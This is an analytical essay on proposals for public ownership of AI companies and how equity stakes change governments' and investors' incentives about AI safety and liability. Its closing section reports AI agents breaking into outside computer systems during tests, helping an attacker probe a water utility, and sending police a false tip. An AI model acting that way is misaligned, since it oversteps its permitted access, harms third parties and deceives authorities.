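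Hill and Menke also object that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the rest grew by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and have nothing left. A permanent fund that paid out 5% a year would distribute only about $540 billion over the decade but would still hold about $1.24 trillion at the end. Nobody has published terms that make clear which of these Altman meant, though the comparison with Alaska suggests a permanent fund.

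Altman argues that a financial interest in AI companies is the best way for the public to share in their gains, and a small share could be worth having even if it did not close the government's deficit. It would do very little for safety, because five percent of the votes would rarely decide anything. Critics such as Zuckerman suspect that the proposal's real purpose is to protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

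The government could gain more control without more shares. It took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but has no board seats there. At U.S. Steel, it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A golden share with a veto over model releases would give a government power over safety whatever its financial stake.

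Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced a deal. On 25 November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the stake as something Altman had discussed in July. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, a true sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would need an act of Congress, and the administration has instead taken stakes one deal at a time. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports the institute's count of 41 deals, but the institute lists only 15 of them as fully closed.

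Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which also holds 5% of its developer's shares, already exists, but the public has no legal claim on it.

### Sanders's levy of half the shares

The Senate bill covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a shareholder who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate their AI business from the rest.

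Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that paying out 5% of it each year would give every American more than $1,000, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The payment would be yearly, not monthly as in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Reason objects that the levy would lower the valuations behind the estimate. It very likely would, but the public would still own half of the remaining value. If the companies lost 40% of their value, the yearly payment would be about $614.

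Finding the cash would be harder. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year, and under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. The fund would depend on company dividends or on its managers choosing to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent heavily on growth rather than paying dividends, and technology companies that do pay them typically distribute less than 1% of their market value a year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person.

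**Votes and board seats.** A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and members could not own AI shares. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority but could not pass one alone. Because the levy takes half of each class of share, it would apparently also dilute the special votes of Anthropic's founders and give the Treasury some of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors.

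The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This is the strongest safety provision in any of the four proposals. It works through control, as Anthropic's trust does, because the commissioners would have no financial stake in the outcome. The bill does not rank the goals, so a commission worried about jobs could approve a release that one worried about accidents would stop.

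American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that placing government representatives with the same instructions on every board could lead competing companies to act together. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but the group doubts anyone could enforce that ban.

That prohibition could make AI less safe. In Tan's model of two developers racing for a prize, neither has a reason to hurry if both receive the same share whoever wins. A fund that owned half of each developer would also receive the same share whoever won, so it would want both to wait until their systems were safer. But the commission could not ask for a joint delay if the law treated it as coordination between competitors.

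**Raising new money.** Whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury for free. Suppose a company is worth 200, and the fund and private owners each own half. It sells shares to raise 10 for a project that is worth what it costs. The company is now worth 210. The fund owns 105 and the new investors own 10, which leaves 95 for the earlier private owners. Those earlier owners would gain only if the project were worth more than twice its cost.

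This would slow developers that depend on selling shares, which people worried about an AI race might welcome. It would also push developers to borrow instead, leaving their owners with less to lose from an accident.

**Who bears the losses.** Sanders has said that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. His office argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that companies, rather than the federal government, would bear any fall in value. The government would pay nothing for its shares, but it would own half of the companies' stock and so bear half of any fall in its value. If the fund lost 80% of its value, people who relied on $1,000 a year would receive $200. However, the bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, which removes one source of moral hazard.

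The bill may also be unconstitutional. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a congressional report that warned of constitutional challenges. An obvious challenge would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The bill calls the transfer a tax, and a court would have to decide whether taking half a company counts as one.

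Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law, and it has not been enacted. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. AP quotes him calling it the best that could be done "at the moment".

### Letting the whole world invest

Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal would leave AI development to companies and encourage people everywhere to buy shares in them. It could involve one officially favoured developer or several competing ones. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to take over the companies, but would still regulate them and could block unsafe products.

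The main argument for foreign ownership is that it would reduce conflict. A country that owns part of the leading developer will profit if that developer succeeds, so it has less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom suggests letting foreign governments and their citizens buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20% for any one country. He accepts that rivals such as China would probably keep their own AI projects, but hopes that owning shares would make those projects smaller or less urgent.

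A company could spread its profits widely and still leave control with very few people, because shares that earn the same profit can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy class A shares, while class B and C shares could be limited to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders and other key parties. If a company had 900 class A shares, 99 class B shares and one class C share, the owner of the class C share would receive 0.1% of the profits and cast 35% of the votes.

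Investors will stay away if they expect the government to seize a successful developer. To reassure them, Bostrom proposes public pledges, treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres spread over several countries. He also describes a technical safeguard in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key. For instance, the data centres might run only while at least four of nine countries kept sending signed messages, so any six could shut them down if the United States broke its promises. The main protection would be political, because powerful people who owned shares would oppose a seizure.

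Some of these measures could weaken liability. American victims who win a court judgment may also be unable to collect from assets that the US government cannot reach. A developer that put its models and data centres abroad might therefore become more judgment-proof even if its wealth stayed the same.

**The inequality estimates.** Bostrom compares this plan with a US national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. For the national project he assumes that all Americans, 4.2% of the world's population, have equal stakes and everyone else has none. When a fraction p of people share something equally and the others get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p, which here gives

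1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

The national project is more unequal by this measure, but the gap is small. The lower figure also describes ownership of shares in general, and shares in the leading AI developers are probably distributed less equally because founders, employees and early investors hold so much of them. An American with no savings would get an equal share of the national project but nothing from open investment.

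Giving the public a small share would matter about as much as the choice between these two models. If a fund held 5% of the shares equally for everyone on Earth, and the other 95% had a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the overall coefficient would be 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.86. Bostrom hopes that charities, state funds and perhaps a body controlled by the United Nations would buy shares for people who can't afford them, but the plan doesn't require this.

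The cryptographer Wei Dai objects that Open Global Investment would reward the founders and early investors who raised the risk of extinction. Bostrom answers that the present system doesn't tax people for creating that risk either, and that punishing them afterwards for following existing incentives might be a mistake. He adds that the plan is compatible with higher taxes, provided they stay well below 100%. His answer is fair for past conduct but less convincing for future releases, because stronger protection for profits makes a reckless release more attractive unless regulation or liability offsets it.

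Others doubt that any American government can bind its successors. Bostrom cites foreign demand for American bonds as evidence that investors still trust the country. Since then, a senator has proposed taking half of every large AI company, and in June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models for several weeks. Investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, so they can't have thought expropriation very likely.

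No government has adopted Bostrom's plan, but share listings have brought the version with several companies closer. When he published it in 2025, ordinary investors could not buy shares in Anthropic or SpaceX directly. They now can, although Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes on most matters and nobody has added the protections against seizure.

### How Alaska and Norway protect their capital

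A public fund gives citizens a lasting stake only if politicians leave the capital alone. In 1976, Alaska voters approved a constitutional amendment that sends at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income to the Permanent Fund and allows the state to use that principal only for investment. The fund now holds about $78 billion, according to The Fulcrum.

The constitution does not protect the investment earnings. These go into a reserve that legislators can spend by a simple majority. For decades they used it mainly to pay residents a dividend set by a formula, but falling oil revenue left the state with a budget deficit. The governor vetoed about half of the dividend money in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the formula did not bind the legislature or the governor. Since 2018 a law has allowed the state to take a percentage, now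 5%, of the fund's average value over five years to pay for both dividends and public services.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not citizens' claim on its income. The Senate bill lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The old formula would have paid more than three times as much in 2025. The state can withdraw five percent of the $78 billion fund, or about $5,300 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, so the 2025 dividend was about a fifth of that amount.

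The fund's rules have weaknesses too. The 5% limit is set by ordinary law, so legislators could exceed it by passing another. Legislators also skipped several of the yearly transfers meant to protect the principal from inflation, though they later made large extra deposits. And because the state can spend only from the reserve, a few years of poor returns could empty it and leave the state legally unable to draw on the fund, even if the principal were still very large.

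Norway relies more on political agreement. Its government puts its net oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad, and parliament must approve every withdrawal. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments estimated that return at 4% until 2017 and have estimated it at 3% since. The fund has well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen according to Zuckerman, so 3% comes to about $11,700 each. The money goes into the national budget rather than to individuals.

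The guideline is not a constitutional rule, and it lets governments spend more in a recession, as they did during the pandemic in 2020, when they exceeded 3% of the fund. So far the agreement has held well, but it limits spending only as a percentage of the fund. As the fund has grown, the budget has come to rely heavily on it, and a fall in share prices would force Norway to choose between cutting services and breaking the guideline.

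Norway's other protection is diversification. It invested its oil income in small stakes in thousands of companies, so the fund could survive the end of oil. Sanders's fund would instead hold half of every company in a single industry.

An AI fund would have trouble setting a steady payment because AI share prices move sharply. If a $7 trillion fund lost half its value and did not recover, payments under Sanders's bill would soon fall by half, from $350 billion to $175 billion, because the bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year. A five-year average would still allow $315 billion after the first full year at the lower value. Payments to households would fall more gradually, but the fund would spend 9% of its remaining value just after a crash.

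A federal AI fund would also start with weaker legal protection than Alaska's fund. One Congress cannot stop a later one from changing an ordinary law, so a future Congress could raise the 5% payout or sell the shares to pay for something else. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent that, and three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it.

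## How owning AI shares changes what foundations, governments and citizens want

A fund that Congress left alone for decades would give every voter a reason to want AI companies to do well. It might also make voters and officials less willing to support safety rules that reduce those companies' profits.

Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion is about to release a new system. If the release succeeds, the company's value rises by half. If it fails, the company becomes worthless and the public suffers $2,000 billion of damage, half of which falls on other businesses. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure at which each holder would still break even on average. This is the holder's gain divided by the sum of the holder's gain and loss.

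| Holder | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with 26% of the company | $130 billion | $260 billion | 33% |
| State with no shares | None | $2,000 billion | 0% |
| State with 5% of the company | $25 billion | $2,050 billion | 1.2% |
| Average citizen, through the state's 5% | $73 | $5,994 | 1.2% |
| Investor with 1% of every company | $5 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
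| Everyone together | $500 billion | $3,000 billion | 14% |

The foundation accepts the most risk because none of the public's $2,000 billion appears in its accounts. A larger stake wouldn't change this, since it would raise the gain and the loss by the same proportion. But $260 billion may be all the foundation has, and its directors might refuse a gamble that could end its work, even if they expected a gain on average.

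The state's position is different because its citizens bear the damage whether or not it owns shares. Losing $50 billion on the shares adds only 2.5% to that damage, while the $25 billion gain is entirely new. The argument that shares weaken the public's caution rests on this mainly positive effect. In the example, owning shares leads a state that would have refused any risk to accept a 1.2% chance of disaster.

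The reply is that a state without shares is too cautious. With a 1% chance of failure, the release is worth an average of $465 billion to everyone combined, yet a state with nothing to gain would block it. Owning 5% of the company moves the state closer to the right decision, and even a state that owned the whole company would not accept a risk of failure above 14%. Shares also matter less if the public benefits in other ways. If success brought people $500 billion of better medicine and cheaper services, the state would accept a 20% risk without shares and a 20.4% risk with a 5% stake.

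This reply depends on the government counting all the damage. Suppose it counts only a tenth, perhaps because only disaster relief appears in its budget. It would then accept a 9% chance of failure if it owned 5% of the company, and a 26% chance, which is far too high, if it owned half. In this example, a government becomes too permissive once its share of the company exceeds the fraction of the damage it counts. A 5% stake is therefore much less dangerous than the 50% in Sanders's bill, unless officials ignore nearly all the harm.

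### When the regulator owns shares

Officials who manage a public fund may be told to maximise its returns, and they would then judge a release as the foundation does. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, Scenarica imagines such an official in a meeting about whether to delay a new model. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI at March's valuation and a six-month delay cut the company's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion. The official would be right to mention this loss, but nobody at the meeting could put an equally precise figure on the accident the delay might prevent.

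The Cato Institute (2026) adds that a government might favour companies in which it holds shares over their smaller competitors. This could harm safety as well as competition if a smaller competitor had the safer product.

Scenarica prefers taxing AI companies to owning them, and reports that Anthropic has suggested a tax-funded dividend. I doubt the difference between taxing and owning is as large as Scenarica makes out. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has an interest in them without owning shares. A 5% stake in what remains after tax would raise its claim to about 25% of profits, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%, a much larger change. Shares do make the cost of caution more visible, because their price can fall on the day of a decision, while lost tax revenue shows up over years.

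Scenarica also argues that earlier government stakes in banks and carmakers caused little trouble because regulators and shareholders both wanted healthy companies. But bank supervisors try to limit risks that shareholders can profit from. The government has sometimes regulated companies despite owning shares in them. In 2010 it tightened fuel-economy standards while the Treasury owned about 60% of General Motors, although the carmakers had agreed to the new standards beforehand.

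In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash says a small public stake could be "political insurance" for AI companies, because giving up a few shares could cost a company less than strict regulation. To keep a stake from working this way, Kalash would put the shares in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and would cap or suspend the shares' voting rights.

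Suspending the votes would give up the influence that some supporters of public ownership most want. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) presents public ownership as a way for the public to influence how a few companies remake work and public life. Votes could help with safety where the law is slow, since a new shareholder policy does not need an act of Congress. But a fund manager who cares only about returns could use the votes to press for faster AI releases.

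If dividends are too small to pay citizens, a fund must sell shares, and Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that it then also loses the votes attached to those shares. A fund that owned half of a company and sold 4% of its holding every year would own only a third of the company after ten years. If citizens voted for larger payments, the fund would have to sell shares faster and would have less control over the company.

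### What the tobacco settlement did to the states

American states have had a financial interest in cigarette sales since 1998, when the largest manufacturers settled lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. The manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states every year forever, and the payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, calculate that this settlement and four earlier ones worked like a tax of about 40 cents a pack.

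The tax gave companies no reward for safety, because a completely safe cigarette would have been taxed the same. States that wanted their full payments also had to charge new manufacturers, which could not have caused the past harm. This protected the old manufacturers from cheaper rivals, and so protected the states' income.

Many states did not want to wait for the money, so they sold bonds to be repaid, with interest, from future settlement payments. According to Viscusi and Hersch, states raised about $16 billion this way between 2000 and 2005.

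The arrangement came under strain in March 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. Before it could appeal, state law required the company to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the plaintiffs could collect their money if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned the states that it might be unable to make a $2.6 billion settlement payment due in April.

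Christine Gregoire, Washington State's attorney general, had helped negotiate the settlement. She said the attorneys general would ask the court for a smaller bond if Illinois lawmakers did not limit it, according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*. Officials who had sued Philip Morris over the harm from smoking were now ready to help it against a million smokers. One anti-tobacco campaigner said the company could clearly pay and was using the states to get its way.

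Bondholders were worried too, and Viscusi and Hersch report that tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value. California cancelled a bond sale, and New York went ahead with a $4.2 billion sale only after promising to cover any shortfall from its own revenue. The judge reduced the appeal bond one day before the April payment was due, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*.

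The attorneys general had a reasonable argument, since a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first, and the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. But several legislatures limited appeal bonds in advance, whatever the merits of the case:

- California capped them at $150 million for companies in the settlement. The law, which the state's tax agency reproduces in CDTFA's *Master Settlement Agreement moneys; security* (2024), gives protecting the settlement money as its purpose.
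- A Missouri bill set a cap of $50 million for the same reason, according to the Missouri Senate's *HCS/SS/SB 242*.
- Florida capped them at $100 million about a month before a jury awarded smokers more than $100 billion in punitive damages. FindLaw's *Money for Nothing* describes this as the legislature coming to the industry's rescue.

Under California's cap, smokers who won $10 billion would have a guarantee for only 1.5% of it while the appeal continued. If the company ran out of money in the meantime, the smokers might never collect the rest. States that had sued to make manufacturers pay for past harm were making it harder for other victims to do the same. Still, 33 states had capped or abolished appeal bonds for all kinds of defendants by 2015, so some of these legislatures might have helped the tobacco companies even without the settlement.

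The payments influenced states even though, in 2003, they made up less than 1% of revenue in every state except Mississippi. A small public stake in AI might therefore influence a government too. Losing one year's payment would have left a sudden budget gap, whereas a larger appeal bond benefited people who might not collect for years. Sanders's fund is meant to pay out $350 billion each year, equal to about 7% of federal revenue.

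States also spent little of the money on reducing smoking. Viscusi and Hersch put the share at 3.5% between 2000 and 2005, compared with 23% for filling gaps in state budgets. Kentucky set aside half of its money to help tobacco farmers.

### Whether selling the payments removed the conflict

In theory, a state that has sold its future payments no longer needs people to smoke, because a fall in sales hurts investors instead. New York's promise to cover any shortfall moved that risk back to the state. Investors in other tobacco bonds have borne losses. In June 2026 a company set up by Nassau County, on Long Island, missed a $36 million payment and became the first issuer of tobacco bonds to default, according to Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). Americans had given up cigarettes faster than the bonds' sellers expected.

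The limited evidence on how states behaved after selling does not fit the theory. In *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006* (2009), Keller, Beyer and colleagues found that states that had sold some or all of their payments spent less per person on telephone services that help people stop smoking. This is only a correlation, and states short of cash may have both sold their payments and spent less on public health. A government that sells its AI shares might likewise spend the proceeds and have nothing left for safety.

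Other states restricted smoking despite profiting from it. Washington increased its spending on tobacco control from $0.19 per person in 2000 to $4.81 in 2005, according to *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State*. The share of adults there who smoked fell from 22.5% in 2001 to 17.6% in 2005, while the national share fell from 22.7% to 20.9%. Washington had sold about $518 million of its settlement income, and its attorney general was the one preparing to help Philip Morris in 2003.

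*State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* describes how Massachusetts and Arizona used ballot initiatives to raise tobacco taxes and spend part of the revenue on reducing smoking. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* gives the example of Britain, which has promoted electric cars even though it collects a lot of tax on fossil fuels. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 21% in 2005 to almost 12% by 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments* (2024), even though the decline reduced every state's settlement income.

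So states kept discouraging smoking year after year despite their financial interest, but they protected the company that paid them when a single court case threatened to bankrupt it. Wyoming similarly let a bankrupt coal company keep mining without a valid guarantee. A government with AI shares might therefore write sensible safety rules and still protect a developer from its victims' claims if a disaster put the developer's survival in doubt.

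### The government's stake in Intel

The federal government bought its stake in Intel in August 2025 with $8.9 billion that it had already promised the company in grants and other awards, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times as much, according to Wilkins and Tucker. At that value, a 20% fall in Intel's share price would cost the government about $8.9 billion.

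*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* observes that the administration has supported Intel since becoming a shareholder, after earlier hostility. President Trump demanded on 7 August that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. But he praised Tan on 11 August, after the two met and before the government announced the deal on 22 August. Owning the shares therefore cannot have caused Trump's change of mind, though negotiating for them might have.

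Under the deal, the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained little control over ordinary decisions. It also received a right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. That discourages Intel from selling them, which suggests that the government cared about keeping chip production in American hands as well as about making money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) emphasizes profit more in explaining the president's interest in AI companies.

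Intel is a poor test of whether government shareholding weakens safety regulation, because regulators don't have to consider whether releasing its ordinary products could cause a catastrophe. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would be a better test. The government owned no shares in either company when it issued its June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. No one knows whether it would have done the same as a shareholder.

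Governments can also want AI companies to move quickly without owning any of them. CoinGape reports that in September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because of competition with China, and only in October said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A 5% stake would probably not make a government that already thinks this way much more impatient.

### Dividends and voters

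A disaster could cost some voters far more than the average loss. If the $2,000 billion of damage in the example fell on a tenth of the population, those people would lose about $58,000 each, while everyone else would lose only a $146 share in the public fund. If voters knew in advance which group they were in, nine out of ten would have the same financial reason as the foundation to accept a 33% chance of failure. But most people do not know, and many care about what happens to others.

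I know of no study that isolates the effect of Alaska's dividend, which began in 1982, on residents' attitudes to oil. Alaskans overwhelmingly favour oil development, according to research cited in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?* (Mahdavi, 2019). But Mahdavi also cites an estimate that one in three jobs in the state depends on oil, and oil revenue lets Alaskans avoid a state income tax. Either could explain their support without the dividend.

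Researchers have instead asked whether oil money makes people less active as citizens. A preliminary draft by Mahdavi examines an earlier programme that paid $100 a month to Alaskans aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Some applicants received approval just before the November 1976 election and others just after, partly because of how officials sorted the forms. Among 448 registered voters, those whose payments began before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote.

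The sample is small and elderly, and the effect may fade once the first cheque is no longer a novelty. By contrast, estimates for Alaska's permanent dividend, covering elections from 1978 to 2000, suggest that it increased turnout for almost 20 years. The Center for Global Development also credits the dividend with making Alaskans unusually interested in public finances. In a 2017 survey, 79% of respondents called the dividend an important source of income for people in their community, according to Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes*.

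Alaskans can defend their dividend without defending the oil industry, because the Permanent Fund receives only about a tenth of the state's petroleum revenue and invests it around the world. Blocking one new oil field would barely change anyone's cheque. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Alaska tightened its rules on preventing oil spills, even though residents had been receiving dividends for seven years. A fund that held only AI companies would tie each cheque much more closely to the industry's share prices, and voters might react more strongly to rules that lowered those prices.

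Norway's experience is also mixed. The state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. The results of a 2021 survey pleased the large parties that support oil exploration (NewsInEnglish.no, 2021). In a later poll, 57% of Norwegians wanted to stop or slow exploration for new oil and gas. The campaign group that paid for the poll published it in Oil Change International's *New Report Reveals Majority of Voters Want Norway to Cut Back*, so the wording of the questions may have raised that figure. Still, public ownership evidently has not stopped people from criticizing the industry.

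### Investors who own a little of everything

A universal owner is an investor, usually a large pension or sovereign wealth fund, with shares in so many companies that its returns follow the whole economy. Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, is the usual example. If one company pollutes a river and a brewery downstream has to clean the water, an investor in both has a financial reason to stop the pollution when it costs the brewery more than it saves the polluter.

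This is why the investor in the table who owns 1% of every company accepts less risk than the foundation. The investor loses $10 billion on the AI company and another $10 billion on the other businesses that the failure damages. The investor still accepts more risk than society as a whole should, because the other half of the damage falls on people and public services rather than companies. In Chen's scenario, where AI profits rise sharply while most households become poorer, a universal owner could profit greatly from the harm.

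Being exposed to the risk does not give an investor much power over it either. An index fund with 1% of Anthropic could not outvote its founders. Fund managers also keep little of the money they save for investors. A manager charging 0.05% a year would earn an extra $10 million a year by preventing the $20 billion loss in the example, while rival funds with the same shares would benefit without doing the work.

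If universal owners controlled the developers, they might slow an AI race, because they would not mind which developer won. In Tan's example, someone who owned both developers would wait for a prize of 62.5 instead of 12.5. If a catastrophe also cost the public 1,000, and half of that fell on other companies in the owner's portfolio, the owner would wait for 187.5. Society would want the developers to wait for 312.5. Common ownership removes the race between the two companies, but the owner still doesn't count the half of the public's loss that falls outside the portfolio.

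The same indifference to who wins could also make companies compete less for customers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) tests this on American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same fund managers. It estimates that tickets on the average route cost 3% to 7% more than they would under separate owners. It also examines BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to ticket prices. Prices rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

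Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disagree in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The usual measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the link with prices came from the passenger shares, not the ownership. This is a serious objection because an airline's prices affect how many passengers it attracts. Economists still dispute whether common ownership raises fares, and it is unclear how a fund manager with a few percent of an airline would persuade it to charge more.

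Even if the first study is right, it shows only that common owners can soften price competition. Whether they would use the same influence to delay a dangerous AI system depends on what else they own. A universal owner also has shares in the businesses that buy AI, so if AI prices rise, it loses on those shares much of what it gains on its shares in developers. A public fund that held only AI developers would not have those losses, so it might welcome higher prices and less competition while doing nothing about harm outside the industry.

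Some investors own parts of several AI developers and also sell them chips or computing power, so they can profit from a race whichever developer wins. In November 2025, Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. As part of the same deal, Nvidia, which sells chips to both developers, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

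## Verifying outcomes and verifying that the stake is still held

An investor that owns shares in a developer and also sells it chips has less to lose from an accident than its shareholding suggests. Anyone who relies on a stake therefore has to check both whether an AI system caused harm and whether the holder would still lose money if it did.

Even the developer may not know about the harm. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's computers during a hacking test. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to the real internet. Anthropic found out about the break-in in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

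### Four ways to define the trigger

Suppose that in a similar break-in in January, an agent under test gets into a payroll company's computers and corrupts its records, costing the company and its customers $200 million. Everyone blames an ordinary software fault until August, when the developer searches its logs and finds the break-in. The developer has $1 billion in escrow, which it forfeits if its systems seriously harm outsiders. Whether it loses the money depends on how the contract defines serious harm.

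| Trigger | When the developer would pay | Accuracy | Cost of deciding | How to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Years later, if the payroll company sues and wins | High, because a court can demand the logs | Millions in legal fees | Settle first |
| Measurable event, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission | August | Good on whether it happened, poor on how much it mattered | Low, if the logs are complete | Keep poor logs or don't search them |
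| AI losses across the industry above $5 billion in a year | Only if other accidents add $4.8 billion | Good on total harm, silent on who caused it | Moderate, since someone must collect claims from every insurer | Difficult for one developer |
| Loss of an independent safety certificate | When the certifier withdraws it, perhaps in August | Depends on the tests | A thorough audit every year | Choose a lenient certifier or withhold evidence |

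AI Frontiers considers court judgments accurate but slow. A developer can also avoid a judgment by settling. It could pay the payroll company $250 million to drop the case and keep the $1 billion, so the contract should count a large settlement as a judgment. Some plaintiffs don't seek money. In September 2026, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, where developers share models and code. The group wants a court order keeping the agents out of other people's computers, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. A trigger based on damages would not go off even if the group won.

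A measurable event can settle the matter within days of its discovery, but the contract has to define the right event. If any unauthorised entry counts, a harmless break-in costs the developer as much as the payroll disaster. If only entries causing more than $100 million of damage count, the two sides will argue about the damage, much as they would in court.

An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but AI Frontiers warns that it weakens each developer's incentive. If five developers each create a fifth of the risk and one halves the risk it creates, the trigger becomes only about 10% less likely.

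A certificate required only for release would have come too late for the Claude break-ins, which happened during testing. The certificate would also have to cover what the developer does with unreleased models.

According to AI Frontiers, the most practical design for now may be one in which a measurable event puts the money into escrow and a court later confirms who was liable. In the example, the custodian already has the money, so it would keep it until the court decided. If that takes four years, and the account earns 4% when the developer could have earned 10%, the wait costs the developer about $200 million, which is a lot for a false alarm but much less than wrongly forfeiting $1 billion.

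The contract also has to cover harm discovered after its term ends. If the contract had ended in June, the developer would have recovered its $1 billion two months before anyone knew about the break-in.

### Developer, deployer or misuser

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, for the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. If the same thing happened in the payroll case, either keeping the test offline or the model refusing to attack a real company would have prevented the damage. Holding each party responsible for any harm that would not have happened without its failure would therefore make the partner and the developer each responsible for the whole $200 million.

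Deployers create the same difficulty when they give an agent more access than it needs. People who misuse an agent add another difficulty because they want the harm. Liu describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Had it succeeded, the attacker would have been the obvious culprit, but the developer might also have been able to block the request, and the utility could have left itself exposed.

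A contract can settle this in advance by making the developer forfeit its money whenever its model carried out the harmful act. The developer can then try to recover the loss from the other parties. This is close to the strict liability that the law professor Paul Ohm recommended to the US Senate for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The rule is harsh on a developer whose customer went to great lengths to get around its safeguards, but it gives the developer a reason to choose careful partners and watch for misuse. It also means victims don't have to argue about contracts between other parties.

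Victims still have to know whose model harmed them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the police system marked the tip as spam. The police learned where the tip came from because Anthropic told them. It may be impossible to trace harm caused by a copy of a model with public weights.

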